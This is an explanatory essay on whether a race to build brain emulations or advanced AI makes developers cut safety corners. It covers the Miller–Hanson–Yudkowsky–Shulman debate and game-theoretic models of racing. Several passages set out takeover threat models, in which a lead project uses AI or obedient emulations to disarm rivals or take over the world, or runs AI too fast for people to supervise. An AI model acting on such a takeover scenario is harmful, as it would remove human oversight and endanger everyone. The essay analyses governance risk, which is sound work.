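# Whether racing to build brain emulations or advanced AI makes developers neglect safety, and the "total war" assumption behind the claim

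## The argument that a race makes everyone neglect safety

In AI governance, the race argument is that competitors building a powerful and dangerous technology will each take less care than all of them would like, because care takes time and the first to finish wins a prize that the others get less of or none of. The economist James Miller made the argument in November 2008 about brain emulation, meaning software that copies a particular person's brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. Others soon applied it to advanced AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work, including AI research. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Miller was taking a warlike state of mind for granted.

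### How far the two technologies have come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation also produces them through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either find the memory or report that it had none.

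Building an emulation requires recordings of neurons at work, a map of the wiring between them (a connectome), and a running model that fits both. Wiring maps are the most advanced of the three. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest so far, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many. Mapping even a whole mouse brain is still out of reach. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and that human checking of the traced neurons would add $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that AI tools have since cut the cost of checking to roughly that of imaging. Recording is harder than mapping.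 Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, and in the tiny worm *C. elegans* the best figure is about half.

The running models are cruder than some of the publicity suggests. In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly, controlled by a model of a fly's brain, that walks to food, stops to groom off virtual dust and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning and hormonal change, and that a handful of outgoing neurons steer body controllers that were trained separately to move like a fly. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, other researchers got a network with a worm's wiring to drive a digital fly body, so a lifelike walk is weak evidence that the modeled fly brain is producing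 it. When new fly demonstrations spread online in September, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but omits their exact strength and delay.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes such a simulation as "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on that goal. A 2026 forum memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, predicts that advanced AI will come first, probably within five to ten years. It estimates that a human emulation would then take about another year, even with superintelligent help, because someone would still have to slice, stain and image a physical brain.

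No AI system does nearly all human intellectual work as of late 2026, though AI already does a good deal of programming and mathematics. So the race to emulation that Miller had in mind remains hypothetical, and the current race is to build advanced AI. Most of the argument also applies to AI, because it depends much more on what the competitors stand to win and lose than on how they build the minds.

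### Three ideas from game theory

Miller's argument uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, drivers who all keep to the right are in a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who moves to the left alone does worse. A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome.

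In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can race by cutting their prices. If both hold their prices, each earns $1,000 a day. If only one cuts, it earns $1,300 and the other earns $400. If both cut, each earns $700. Each station earns more by cutting, whether its rival holds ($1,300 rather than $1,000) or cuts ($700 rather than $400). So both cut, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and each earns $300 a day less than if both had held.

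In an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, each side's best choice is restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and racing if it expects the other to race. Two tables of diners in a small restaurant can be in such a game. Nobody gains by shouting while the other table talks quietly, but once the other table is loud, people have to raise their voices to hear each other. A quiet room and a noisy room are both equilibria, and which one results depends on what each table expects of the other.

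The remedy depends on which of these games a race resembles. Reassurance can lead both sides to cooperate in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where somebody has to change the payoffs or bind both sides to a rule.

### Miller's post and Hanson's reply

In late 2008 Hanson, of George Mason University, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how suddenly machine intelligence might arrive. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later collected the posts along with the participants' comments. Hanson had sketched a future in which some project starts to sell emulations once they cost well under the wages of the workers they replace, and firms and nations adopt them as they would any cheaper technology. Miller, who has taught economics at Smith College since 1996, offered a different scenario in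 a guest post of 22 November, *Billion Dollar Bots*. ("Bots" was the debate's first word for emulations; the participants soon settled on "ems".)

The post starts from the premise that more hardware can make up for worse software, so the first emulation might run on billions of dollars' worth of machines. Miller imagined a group with $300 million that rents computers at off-peak hours instead of buying them. If a thousand hours were enough to prove that the emulation worked, the group could use roughly $3 billion of hardware. It would accept a large loss for a place in the history books. The emulation might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. But because computing kept getting cheaper, everyone would conclude that cheap emulations were coming and would remake society within their lifetimes.

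In Miller's scenario, this expectation sets off the race years before emulations matter to the economy. Governments would put trillions into "bot Manhattan Projects", and the gains from winning would be so high that each government would have an interest in not worrying too much about "bot friendliness". Miller wrote that the US and Chinese militaries might fall into a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone slow down to ensure friendliness, but each would be better off taking huge chances to improve its odds of winning, "regardless of what the other military did".

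In the debate, "friendliness" meant what people now mostly call safety. Hanson had earlier used the word for the question of whether one competitor would dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that it referred to what a mind ultimately wants and does, so a mind far more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. An emulation begins with a human being's motives, and the danger lies in what its developers do to it afterwards. Hanson expected them to try many shortcuts in the software while checking that the emulation "stayed sane". Yudkowsky feared that smart people who had seemed nice at first would all slowly go insane in the same way.

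Miller saw one hopeful possibility, a very lopsided race. If the US were so far ahead that China did not try to win, the US military might think it could go slow. Given China's growth rate, Miller doubted this would happen.

Hanson replied in the comments that Miller, Yudkowsky and another participant, Carl Shulman, were assuming that people will assume they are in a total war and act accordingly. He added, "There need not be a 'race' to 'win.'" By *total war* Hanson meant a conflict in which each side believes that the other seeks total victory, that surrender is unacceptable and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. He made the full case in a later post. Miller answered by suggesting that Hanson consider what John von Neumann would do. Von Neumann, a founder of game theory, had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union.

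How much the reply weakens Hanson's argument depends on which beliefs he had in mind. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, it does not matter whether the US military expects China to hurry or to hold back, because hurrying is the better choice either way. Such expectations decide the outcome only in an assurance game. But beliefs about what a victorious rival would do determine how bad losing looks, and therefore which game the two sides think they are in. A government that expects to trade with the winner faces different payoffs from one that expects the winner to crush it. Hanson goes further when he says there is no race to win, because he is disputing that there is a prize.

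### The five premises

The post is short and leaves much of its reasoning unstated. Shulman supplied a good part of it in comments and posts around the same time, and in 2011 Shulman and Armstrong set out a version for AI in the outline of a paper on arms races. Put together, the argument needs five premises:

1. The first to arrive gains a decisive lead, one large enough to stop rivals from catching up or resisting.
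2. A rival's success is nearly as bad as disaster, meaning a catastrophic failure of the technology that destroys the prize for everyone.
3. Care costs time.
4. The racer bears only part of the danger that its haste creates.
5. No binding agreement is available.

Shulman argued that the leading project could gain a decisive lead through research. Once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, the project could run millions of copies of its engineers on a nation's computers to develop better emulations. Shulman and Armstrong expected AI that does AI research to have the same effect. They thought a state only months behind might be many generations of technology behind, and that the leader might then be able to disarm even rivals with nuclear weapons. To indicate how long such a gap could last, they pointed out that the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in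 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Hanson did not accept that emulation was *winner-take-all*, meaning that whoever had it first would gain the option of dominating everyone else, whatever anyone intended. He thought it was no more winner-take-all than most technologies that displace competitors through lower costs.

Miller's post never argues that a rival's success would be nearly as bad as disaster, but its argument depends on an assumption close to that. A military that could live comfortably with a Chinese success would have little reason to take huge risks to prevent one. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Miller described ten people on an island with limited food, any one of whom might live longest by killing the rest. Shulman thought that a state able to disarm all the others safely would tend to do so. That would be very bad for the others, but still some way short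 of disaster. Shulman expected most victors to begin by disarming people and consolidating power, killing only where necessary to stop rival projects.

That care costs time seems to me-too obvious to dispute until one asks which kind of care.

Testing an emulation for changes in its motives means running copies under many conditions and going back to a saved version when something has gone wrong. A project that skips this moves faster. Shulman and Armstrong point out that more computing power speeds up AI progress but also lets AI systems act too fast, or in too many copies, for people to supervise them in detail. But some safety work also makes the product more reliable, so even a developer in a hurry has good reason to do it.

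An accident caused by rushing advanced AI would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to the winner. Shulman and Armstrong add that the powers that are most optimistic about the risk, or take it least seriously, would be more likely to take the lead. But each developer bears part of the danger, because a disaster would also destroy what it hoped to win, so even a wholly selfish developer has some reason to be careful.

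Shulman told Hanson in 2008 that an unstable arms race of this kind left two options, treaties with inspection or trust in the motives of the leading developer, and that he preferred treaties. Miller's hope for a large US lead amounts to the second option. The 2011 outline explains why treaties would be hard. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor far more of a country's activity. A state that cheated successfully might also become too strong to punish. But the outline also argues that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, and suggests that early AI systems might help to enforce the rules. A binding agreement would therefore be difficult, but the premise requires a stronger claim than that.

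### What the conclusion says

The *safety level* is the probability that the winner's project avoids disaster. The conclusion is that, in the Nash equilibrium, developers choose a lower safety level than they would all prefer under a common rule, meaning a speed limit or safety standard that binds every developer. The comparison is with the safety level under that rule, not with perfect safety or the care that a developer with no rivals would take.

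Miller's "huge chances" suggest a much stronger claim, that competitors will end up with almost no safety at all. Suppose every developer would welcome a rule that gave a 98% chance of avoiding disaster, and competition lowers that chance to 95%. The race has then more than doubled the risk, from 2% to 5%, and everyone is worse off, but the developers have still put a great deal of effort into safety. A drop to 10% would be a different kind of outcome, and we would need different evidence to expect it.

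The milder conclusion, that a race makes developers somewhat less careful, can hold even when some of the premises are only partly true. Two firms competing for profits, with no prospect of dominating anyone, may still each test a little less. The stronger conclusion, that developers take almost no care, is much harder to reach. Even a developer who thinks a rival's success is exactly as bad as disaster wants its own project to work, and it gains nothing from a victory that ends in disaster. It would abandon nearly all care only if rushing greatly increased its chance of coming first.

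## What "total war" means and whether expecting it brings it about

Governments would be unlikely to take Miller's "huge chances" with a technology unless they feared what would happen if someone else got it first. Hanson argued in *Total Tech Wars*, published on 29 November 2008, a week after Miller's post, that much of this fear comes from how people choose to see a new technology.

### From a new technology to a total war

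Hanson was answering Yudkowsky and Shulman. Yudkowsky had imagined a state that gets emulated researchers one day before anyone else, in a world that already has advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). Within an hour the emulations might run at 100,000 times human speed, and an hour later at a million times. The state could publish its methods and let everyone join in, but it would have to trust that no partner was holding back a trick for running emulations ten times faster. In Hanson's peaceful scenario, humans keep their wealth because the emulations obey. Shulman argued that a state could also order obedient emulations to take over the world, and he doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology to a private firm.

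Hanson replied that a new technology usually makes the world richer, though some people gain more than others and a few lose, so anyone can choose to describe any technology as a contest. People can also describe any conflict as a total war. A side that does so concludes that it must never cooperate and can tolerate little dissent or luxury at home. It may still do better to delay fighting, grow quietly for years, and turn its wealth into weapons only for a final blow. A "total tech war" combines the two views by treating one technology as the crucial battle, so nobody may share it and everybody must hurry.

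Hanson called total war a self-fulfilling prophecy, which exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". He conceded that someone with enough reason to think powerful others saw a technology as total war might have to treat it that way too, which is the reasoning of an assurance game.

He also conceded that emulation was the largest disruption he could foresee, and that large disruptions unsettle rivals. Suppose one country has a 70% chance of staying ahead of another. A technology that completely reshuffled their positions would give each a 50% chance, which would frighten the leader and encourage the laggard. How sudden the reshuffle is depends on which part of the technology arrives last. If scanning and brain modeling are ready while computers are still expensive, emulations will displace workers gradually as computing gets cheaper. If the last breakthrough in modeling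 comes when computers are already cheap, the group that makes it could suddenly become enormously rich.

Still, Hanson saw no special connection between emulation and war, except that emulation would be a big technology. Anyone who doesn't think that all big technologies produce total wars, he argued, has to explain why this one would. He wrote that most conflicts in our society take place within "systems of peace and property", where winners rarely hurt others much by spending what they have won. He hoped that emulation firms would seek profits for their shareholders and be willing to depend on one another.

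His last argument was that people are biased towards seeing technologies as wars. Governments have wasted money on many projects on the grounds that their region had to win some race. They are bad at guessing which races they can win, and they overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others dominate. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a government announces a race, but it doesn't show whether a particular race is real. Shulman had offered a reason why emulation might be different, since few earlier inventions could serve as both a workforce and an army.

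### A belief or a property of the technology

Yudkowsky said in the comments that he would never have called his scenario a "total tech war". He thought the term sounded combative and was inaccurate, because a winner-take-all technology need not lead to any fighting. The next day, in *Singletons Rule OK*, he defined such a technology as one that gives its holder the option to become a *singleton*, whatever anyone's attitude. The word is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. The holder could also decline the option.

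In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape:

- **Smooth:** nobody comes to dominate, even if the participants keep their discoveries to themselves.
- **Steep unless shared:** a participant that keeps its discoveries to itself can pull ahead by compound growth and dominate the rest. If everyone shares, the leader holds only a small part of the total progress.
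- **Cliffs:** even if everyone has shared everything so far, the next discovery can give whoever makes it the option of taking over. Or somebody can leave the sharing agreement, work alone and still win.

Sharing could matter a great deal in the steep landscape. Suppose one project improves its technology by 20% a month and another by 10%. After two years, the ratio between their levels of technology will have grown about eightfold. If they had shared their methods and both improved by 20% a month, the ratio would have stayed the same. Yudkowsky thought that only this landscape allows self-fulfilling prophecies, since each side will share only if it expects the other to. He guessed that nanotechnology fits this landscape and that AI fits the one with cliffs.

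He was right about who ends up dominant, but expectations can start a conflict in any of the three. Two governments in a smooth landscape may wrongly believe that they are near a cliff, and race or attack each other over a prize that does not exist. Hanson argued later in the exchange that even if AI systems cannot easily take over the world, a project that announces a plan to do so could "induce serious and harmful conflict". In a landscape with cliffs, expectations affect whether rivals make a binding agreement before one of them reaches the edge. Yudkowsky mentioned agreements enforced by continuous monitoring or by the parties examining each other's source code.

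Hanson did not accept that the two terms were different when everything was at stake. It made little difference, he said, whether the winners shot you or starved you to death. And since anything can look winner-take-all to someone who expects others to see it that way, he wanted a separate argument that AI was more so than other technologies. To show that it was far more so than anything humans had ever seen would take "a damn good additional argument". He allowed that the landscape might supply one, but said he had not seen it yet. That was a fair demand, because Yudkowsky's comment places AI among the cliffs without giving evidence that it belongs there. (Evidence on how large leads become has its own section below.)

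But Hanson was wrong to merge the terms. Yudkowsky asked what he would do if a winner-take-all scenario turned out to be true, and Hanson answered that in a total war he would fight. Yudkowsky said that someone near a cliff would first ask how to avoid a war there. Hanson then said that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join his coalition. So he too could imagine a dominant winner worth supporting. Yudkowsky also denied that building an AI amounted to declaring war on the world, since he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson replied that a person who steps on an ant may not be trying very hard, but to the ant it might look like total war. Those who might lose a race will react to how the project looks to them, and a rival government has little reason to trust a stranger's good intentions.

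Miller thought Hanson and Yudkowsky were talking about different periods. In his reading, Hanson claimed that no group would dominate soon after the first emulations, while Yudkowsky claimed that one group would dominate, or total war would be likely, around the time of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI). Both could be right if the first emulations and the intelligence explosion were far enough apart.

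### Four terms and two cases

In a *zero-sum* contest, one side's gains always equal the other's losses. An *arms race* is a competition in weapons. Writers on AI often use these terms interchangeably with total war and winner-take-all, but all four have different meanings. The table applies all four to the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons and to two firms trying to patent the same drug.

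| Term | What it describes | US nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Patent race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total war | What the parties believe about each other | Some Americans thought in these terms, but their government did not act on them | No |
| Winner-take-all | What the technology allows its first holder to do | Perhaps, for a few years | No, the winner dominates one market for a time |
| Zero-sum | How gains and losses add up | No, both sides would lose by a war | Roughly, between the two firms, but patients gain |
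| Arms race | What the parties are building | Yes | No |

The American nuclear monopoly is the nearest thing to a historical test. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* retells it as the story of a country called Nacirema, where a world-famous genius proposes that the rival must submit to inspections showing it is not developing the technology, "or be destroyed". Von Neumann and others did want the United States to strike while it could. The United States instead proposed international control of atomic energy, failed to get Soviet agreement, and then let the monopoly run out. A state can hold something like a winner-take-all option and not use it, as Yudkowsky's definition allows. Hanson's definition fits this history less well, because some influential Americans believed they were already in a struggle to the death, and no total war followed. The belief has to take hold among people with the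 power to act on it.

The case is weak evidence against Shulman, however. He expected a state to disarm the others if it could do so *safely*, and the United States could not. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe, and keeping the Soviet Union disarmed would have required inspectors throughout a large, hostile country.

Hanson went too far when he wrote that there need not be a race to win, because the peaceful world of property and profit he describes contains plenty of races. In a race to patent a drug, for example, the winner can exclude its competitors from that product for some years, so a firm may well hurry its tests to finish first, even if the firms feel no hostility toward each other. The loser may have wasted a good deal of research, but it keeps its other products, can try to buy a licence, and may copy the drug when the patent expires. Total-war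 beliefs make losing look far worse, which can make competitors hurry much more.

AI has features of both cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a technology with many uses rather than a weapon. But they agree that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

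### When a deal is impossible

Even bitter rivals have a reason to settle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, observes that fighting wastes resources, so rational states should be able to find an agreement that both prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each can expect 40 from a war, so both gain from any division that leaves each with more than 40. A government that thinks every dispute is zero-sum will overlook these agreements because it ignores the combined 20 that the two states would lose by fighting.

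Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states may still fight. The first is private information. Leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have reason to bluff. AI makes this worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that inspectors cannot count AI as they can planes or missiles, so both sides in a dispute may think they would win.

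The second reason is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them would later have an incentive to break it. A coming shift in power can create such a problem. Suppose one of the two states, the leader, is about to finish a technology that will raise its chance of winning a war from 50% to 95%. After that it can expect 85 from a war, so its rival cannot count on keeping more than 15. The rival can get 40 by attacking now. The leader would promise it 45 to wait, and both would be better off, but once the leader has the technology it will have no reason to keep the promise, so the rival attacks.

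A smaller shift need not lead to war. If the leader's chance of winning were to rise only to 60%, the rival could still hope to keep as much as 50 later, and would have reason to wait. In this example a settlement becomes impossible only when the shift exceeds 20 percentage points, which equals the two sides' combined cost of fighting. Fearon insists that a rival's growing power does not by itself explain preventive war; the problem is that the growing state cannot commit now to limiting its demands later. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism behind the different kinds of commitment problem that Fearon had described.

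This exception supports a good deal of what Shulman said. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discusses a transformation too fast for human beings to deliberate about or supervise, which would shift power faster than any of Fearon's historical examples. Rivals would then have little reason to trust a leader's promise to be generous afterwards. That is a serious problem for Shulman's second option, trust in the leader, and a reason to prefer the first, treaties with inspection, because a treaty can limit the shift itself. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* similarly proposes capping increases in AI capabilities for a possible conflict between AI systems and human beings. The mechanism also works without the beliefs that Hanson blamed, since neither state in the example hates the other or wants total victory.

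But it works only if the shift is large and fast, which Hanson was disputing. Fearon himself has doubts in the case of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite his contribution to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection on US-Chinese competition. He argues there that countermeasures could block attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even superintelligent AI would have difficulty overcoming them.

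Attacking a nuclear power would also do the attacker far more than 10 in damage. If a war would do each side 60 in damage, an attack is worth −10 to the rival, and it does better to give in, even if it ends up with nothing. Its choice again depends on its beliefs about the winner, much as Hanson said. If it expects the victor to do something terrible to its people, it might value defeat at −40. An attack then gives it an even chance of 100 or −40, less 60 for the damage, which comes to −30 and is better than the −40 it expects from giving in.

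Forecasts disagree about how likely a war over AI is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They argue that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that a cyberattack might not stop a rival's program, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think war would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

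A state that cannot trust its rival's promises and is afraid to attack can still try to develop the technology first. Racing also harms both rivals, so Fearon's question about war applies here too: why do they not agree to avoid it? Often, as with war, it is because neither can be sure the other would keep the agreement. Between nuclear powers, a commitment problem therefore seems more likely to lead to a hurried race than to a war.

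### Whether talk of a race starts one

If expecting a total war can help bring it about, the way people talk about it matters too. Hanson warned against creating a total war "by sloppy discussion of it as a possibility", and was mildly horrified that anyone might encourage one. Shulman shared the horror but replied, in the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, that accurate discussion has benefits to weigh against the danger. Governments, for instance, cannot negotiate a way out of a race without discussing it.

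The argument moved to AI policy about ten years later. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of race language as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. It acknowledges that the language had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". It argues that describing AI competition as an arms race misidentifies the danger and creates new ones.

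Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that electricity, cars and computers gave no country a lasting victory. Edison got rich from electricity, but every developed country now has it. Alexander thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, whereas a country without stealth bombers just had slightly worse planes. In his view, AI would resemble nuclear weapons only in a "fast takeoff", in which a side with a six-month lead could develop fusion power and starships overnight. He argues that safety would then matter more than ever, because nobody would have time to correct the AI's mistakes between one level of ability and the next. He accuses many people of inconsistency for calling AI just another technology when someone raises safety, but a race that the country must win when someone proposes delay.

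Alexander's argument repeats Hanson's demand for a special argument and adds examples. The examples don't prove quite as much as Alexander suggests, because being behind for a few decades can be disastrous if a war comes in the meantime. Germany fought the Second World War with a largely horse-drawn army against enemies who had far more trucks, though its shortage of oil and smaller industry had a lot to do with that. Alexander does allow that AI might change the outcome of a badly timed war.

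He also doubts that it would matter much who won. A world after a fast takeoff would be so rich that any victor who was not a sadist could let everyone else live well, and he thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all pass that test. If governments agreed, the premise that a rival's success is nearly as bad as disaster would fail. But American officials have not talked as though they agree. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, and Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who collect these statements, also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials may revive the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind looks worse.

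It is much less clear whether China is in the same race. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has at times loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be surprising if it believed it was in a total war. They quote ÓhÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and world dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". They fear that China will feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

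Some people who describe AI development as a race benefit from doing so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes race language as a political tool that weakens regulation at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. For example, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. But self-interest doesn't explain everything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a press account in which senior Biden officials were blunter in private than in public, saying that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. Since they said this in private, they probably believed it.

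All this shows that American leaders expect a race and that the expectation affects their arguments about regulation. It is much weaker evidence that talk of a race has made China race, and hardly anyone has tried to measure such an effect. But the atomic bomb shows that fear of a rival can lead a country to build a weapon even when the rival is far behind. The United States began its project largely out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, though the German project never came close. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

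Better information or calmer language can help most if the race is an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is such a game, which they call a "trust dilemma", rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that make the race look necessary also make it self-defeating, because if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival, racing for it risks a war between great powers and the loss of control over the AI. Whether states face such a game depends on how they value each outcome, which the next section discusses.

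*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a critic of the US-China story who says that the actual race to artificial general intelligence is mainly between American companies. These companies operate under the same government and courts, and none of them expects to be conquered by another. In that respect they are more like the drug firms than the nuclear powers, but competition can still make them hurry.

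## Fast or slow development: how the payoffs decide

Suppose two developers are building advanced AI and each can go slowly or fast. Whether they race depends on how much danger going fast adds, how much it improves the odds of winning, and how bad each thinks losing would be. The numbers in the example below are invented for illustration.

### A worked example

Each developer values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster, which ruins everything for both developers, at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0, a developer doesn't care who wins. At e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as disaster.

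A winner that has gone slowly avoids disaster with probability a = 0.9, and one that has gone fast with probability b = 0.6. Developers going at the same speed each win half the time. If only one goes fast, it wins with probability q = 0.8. (Real developers can choose any degree of care, and also when to launch, which later sections allow for.) A developer can then expect:

- a(1 − e/2) if both go slowly
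- b(1 − e/2) if both go fast
- qb + (1 − q)a(1 − e) if it alone goes fast
- (1 − q)a + qb(1 − e) if it alone goes slowly

For instance, a lone fast developer wins 80% of the time and avoids disaster in 60% of those cases, which contributes 0.48. Its slow rival wins the other 20% and avoids disaster in 90% of those cases, which contributes 0.18 × (1 − e).

In the tables, the rows are the developer's own choice and the numbers are its own payoffs. The rival faces the same table. With mild enmity, going slowly is better whatever the rival does:

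| e = 0.2 | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| **Fast** | 0.62 | 0.54 |

At e = 0.5 the best choice is to do what the rival does, so this is an assurance game:

| e = 0.5 | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 0.675 | 0.42 |
| **Fast** | 0.57 | 0.45 |

At e = 1 going fast is always better, though both would prefer 0.45 each to 0.30 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Miller described for the American and Chinese militaries:

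| e = 1 | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| **Fast** | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Against a fast rival, slow development is worth 0.66 − 0.48e and fast development is worth 0.6 − 0.3e, so fast is better when enmity (e) is above 0.33. Against a slow rival, slow is worth 0.9 − 0.45e and fast is worth 0.66 − 0.18e, so fast is better only when e is above about 0.89. With these numbers, Miller's claim that each side gains by hurrying "regardless" holds only when enmity is close to the maximum. Between 0.33 and 0.89 the developers are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching the other's choice.

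### What fear can and cannot do

In an assurance game, a developer has to guess what its rival will do. At e = 0.5, where the developer moderately dislikes losing, going fast gains 0.03 if the rival is fast and loses 0.105 if the rival is slow. If p is the probability that the rival is fast, going fast is the better choice when 0.03p exceeds 0.105(1 − p), or when p is above about 78%. The developer therefore needs strong evidence that its rival is rushing before it does the same. At e = 0.8, where the developer dreads losing, the possible gain is 0.084 and the possible loss only 0.024, so it needs little more than a suspicion, with p above 22%.

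Hanson's self-fulfilling war fits this range well. A government that comes to believe its rival wants total victory will probably think the rival more likely to hurry, which raises p. It will also mind more if the rival wins, which raises e and so lowers the p at which hurrying becomes the better choice.

One side's alarm can also make the other side hurry. Suppose one government has e = 1 and hurries whatever its rival does. A rival with e = 0.5 that knows this will hurry too, because hurrying gives it 0.45 and going slowly gives it 0.42, although it could have had 0.675 with a calmer opponent. A rival with e = 0.2 will still go slowly. So one government's belief in total war is enough to start a race with a moderately worried rival, but not with a relaxed one.

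Even total-war payoffs don't guarantee a race. If e stays at 1 but b, the probability that a fast winner avoids disaster, falls from 0.6 to 0.4, a developer who goes fast against a slow rival expects only 0.32, less than the 0.45 from going slowly too. Going fast is still better against a fast rival (0.20 versus 0.18), so the enemies are in an assurance game. If b falls to 0.3, going slowly is better even against a fast rival (0.18 versus 0.15), because a one-in-five chance of winning with a fairly safe AI is worth more than an even chance of winning with one that will probably cause a disaster.

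The opposite case matters more for ordinary business. If a fast winner avoids disaster 88% of the time and a slow one 90%, then e = 0.1 is enough to create a prisoner's dilemma. Going fast is worth 0.866 against 0.855 for going slow if the rival is slow, and 0.836 against 0.814 if the rival is fast. Two firms that barely mind losing will therefore both go fast and accept the extra two percentage points of risk. In this model, developers accept a large extra risk only when enmity is great, but hardly any enmity is enough for them to accept a small one.

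Yudkowsky's three landscapes (smooth, steep unless shared, and cliffs) describe the technology, which limits what a winner can do to everyone else. Enmity, e, reflects a developer's values and measures how much it would mind losing to a particular rival. A developer near a cliff may still have a low e if it trusts its rival. In a smooth landscape, even a hated rival can do little with its victory, so a government that understands this should also have a fairly low e.

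Rivals can also lower e on purpose. Hanson noted, in a list that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, that firms with big shares in each other, or with shared values, may mind less if others win. Suppose two firms care only about profit and the winner of their market takes all of it, so e = 1. If each buys 30% of the other, a firm's shareholders get 70% of the prize when it wins and 30% when its rival does. The rival's success is then worth 43% as much to them as their own firm's, so e falls to 0.57. That turns the prisoner's dilemma in the example into an assurance game, though competition authorities might well object to the purchase.

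### Miller on investors

Miller wrote about firms in 2012, in the popular book *Singularity Rising* and in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*. In the chapter, Miller supposes that a firm trying to build advanced AI can end in one of three ways. It fails and its investors lose money, it succeeds and they get rich, or its AI sets off an intelligence explosion that makes money worthless. Money might lose its value because everybody is dead, because nothing is scarce any more, or because whoever is in charge ignores what people used to own.

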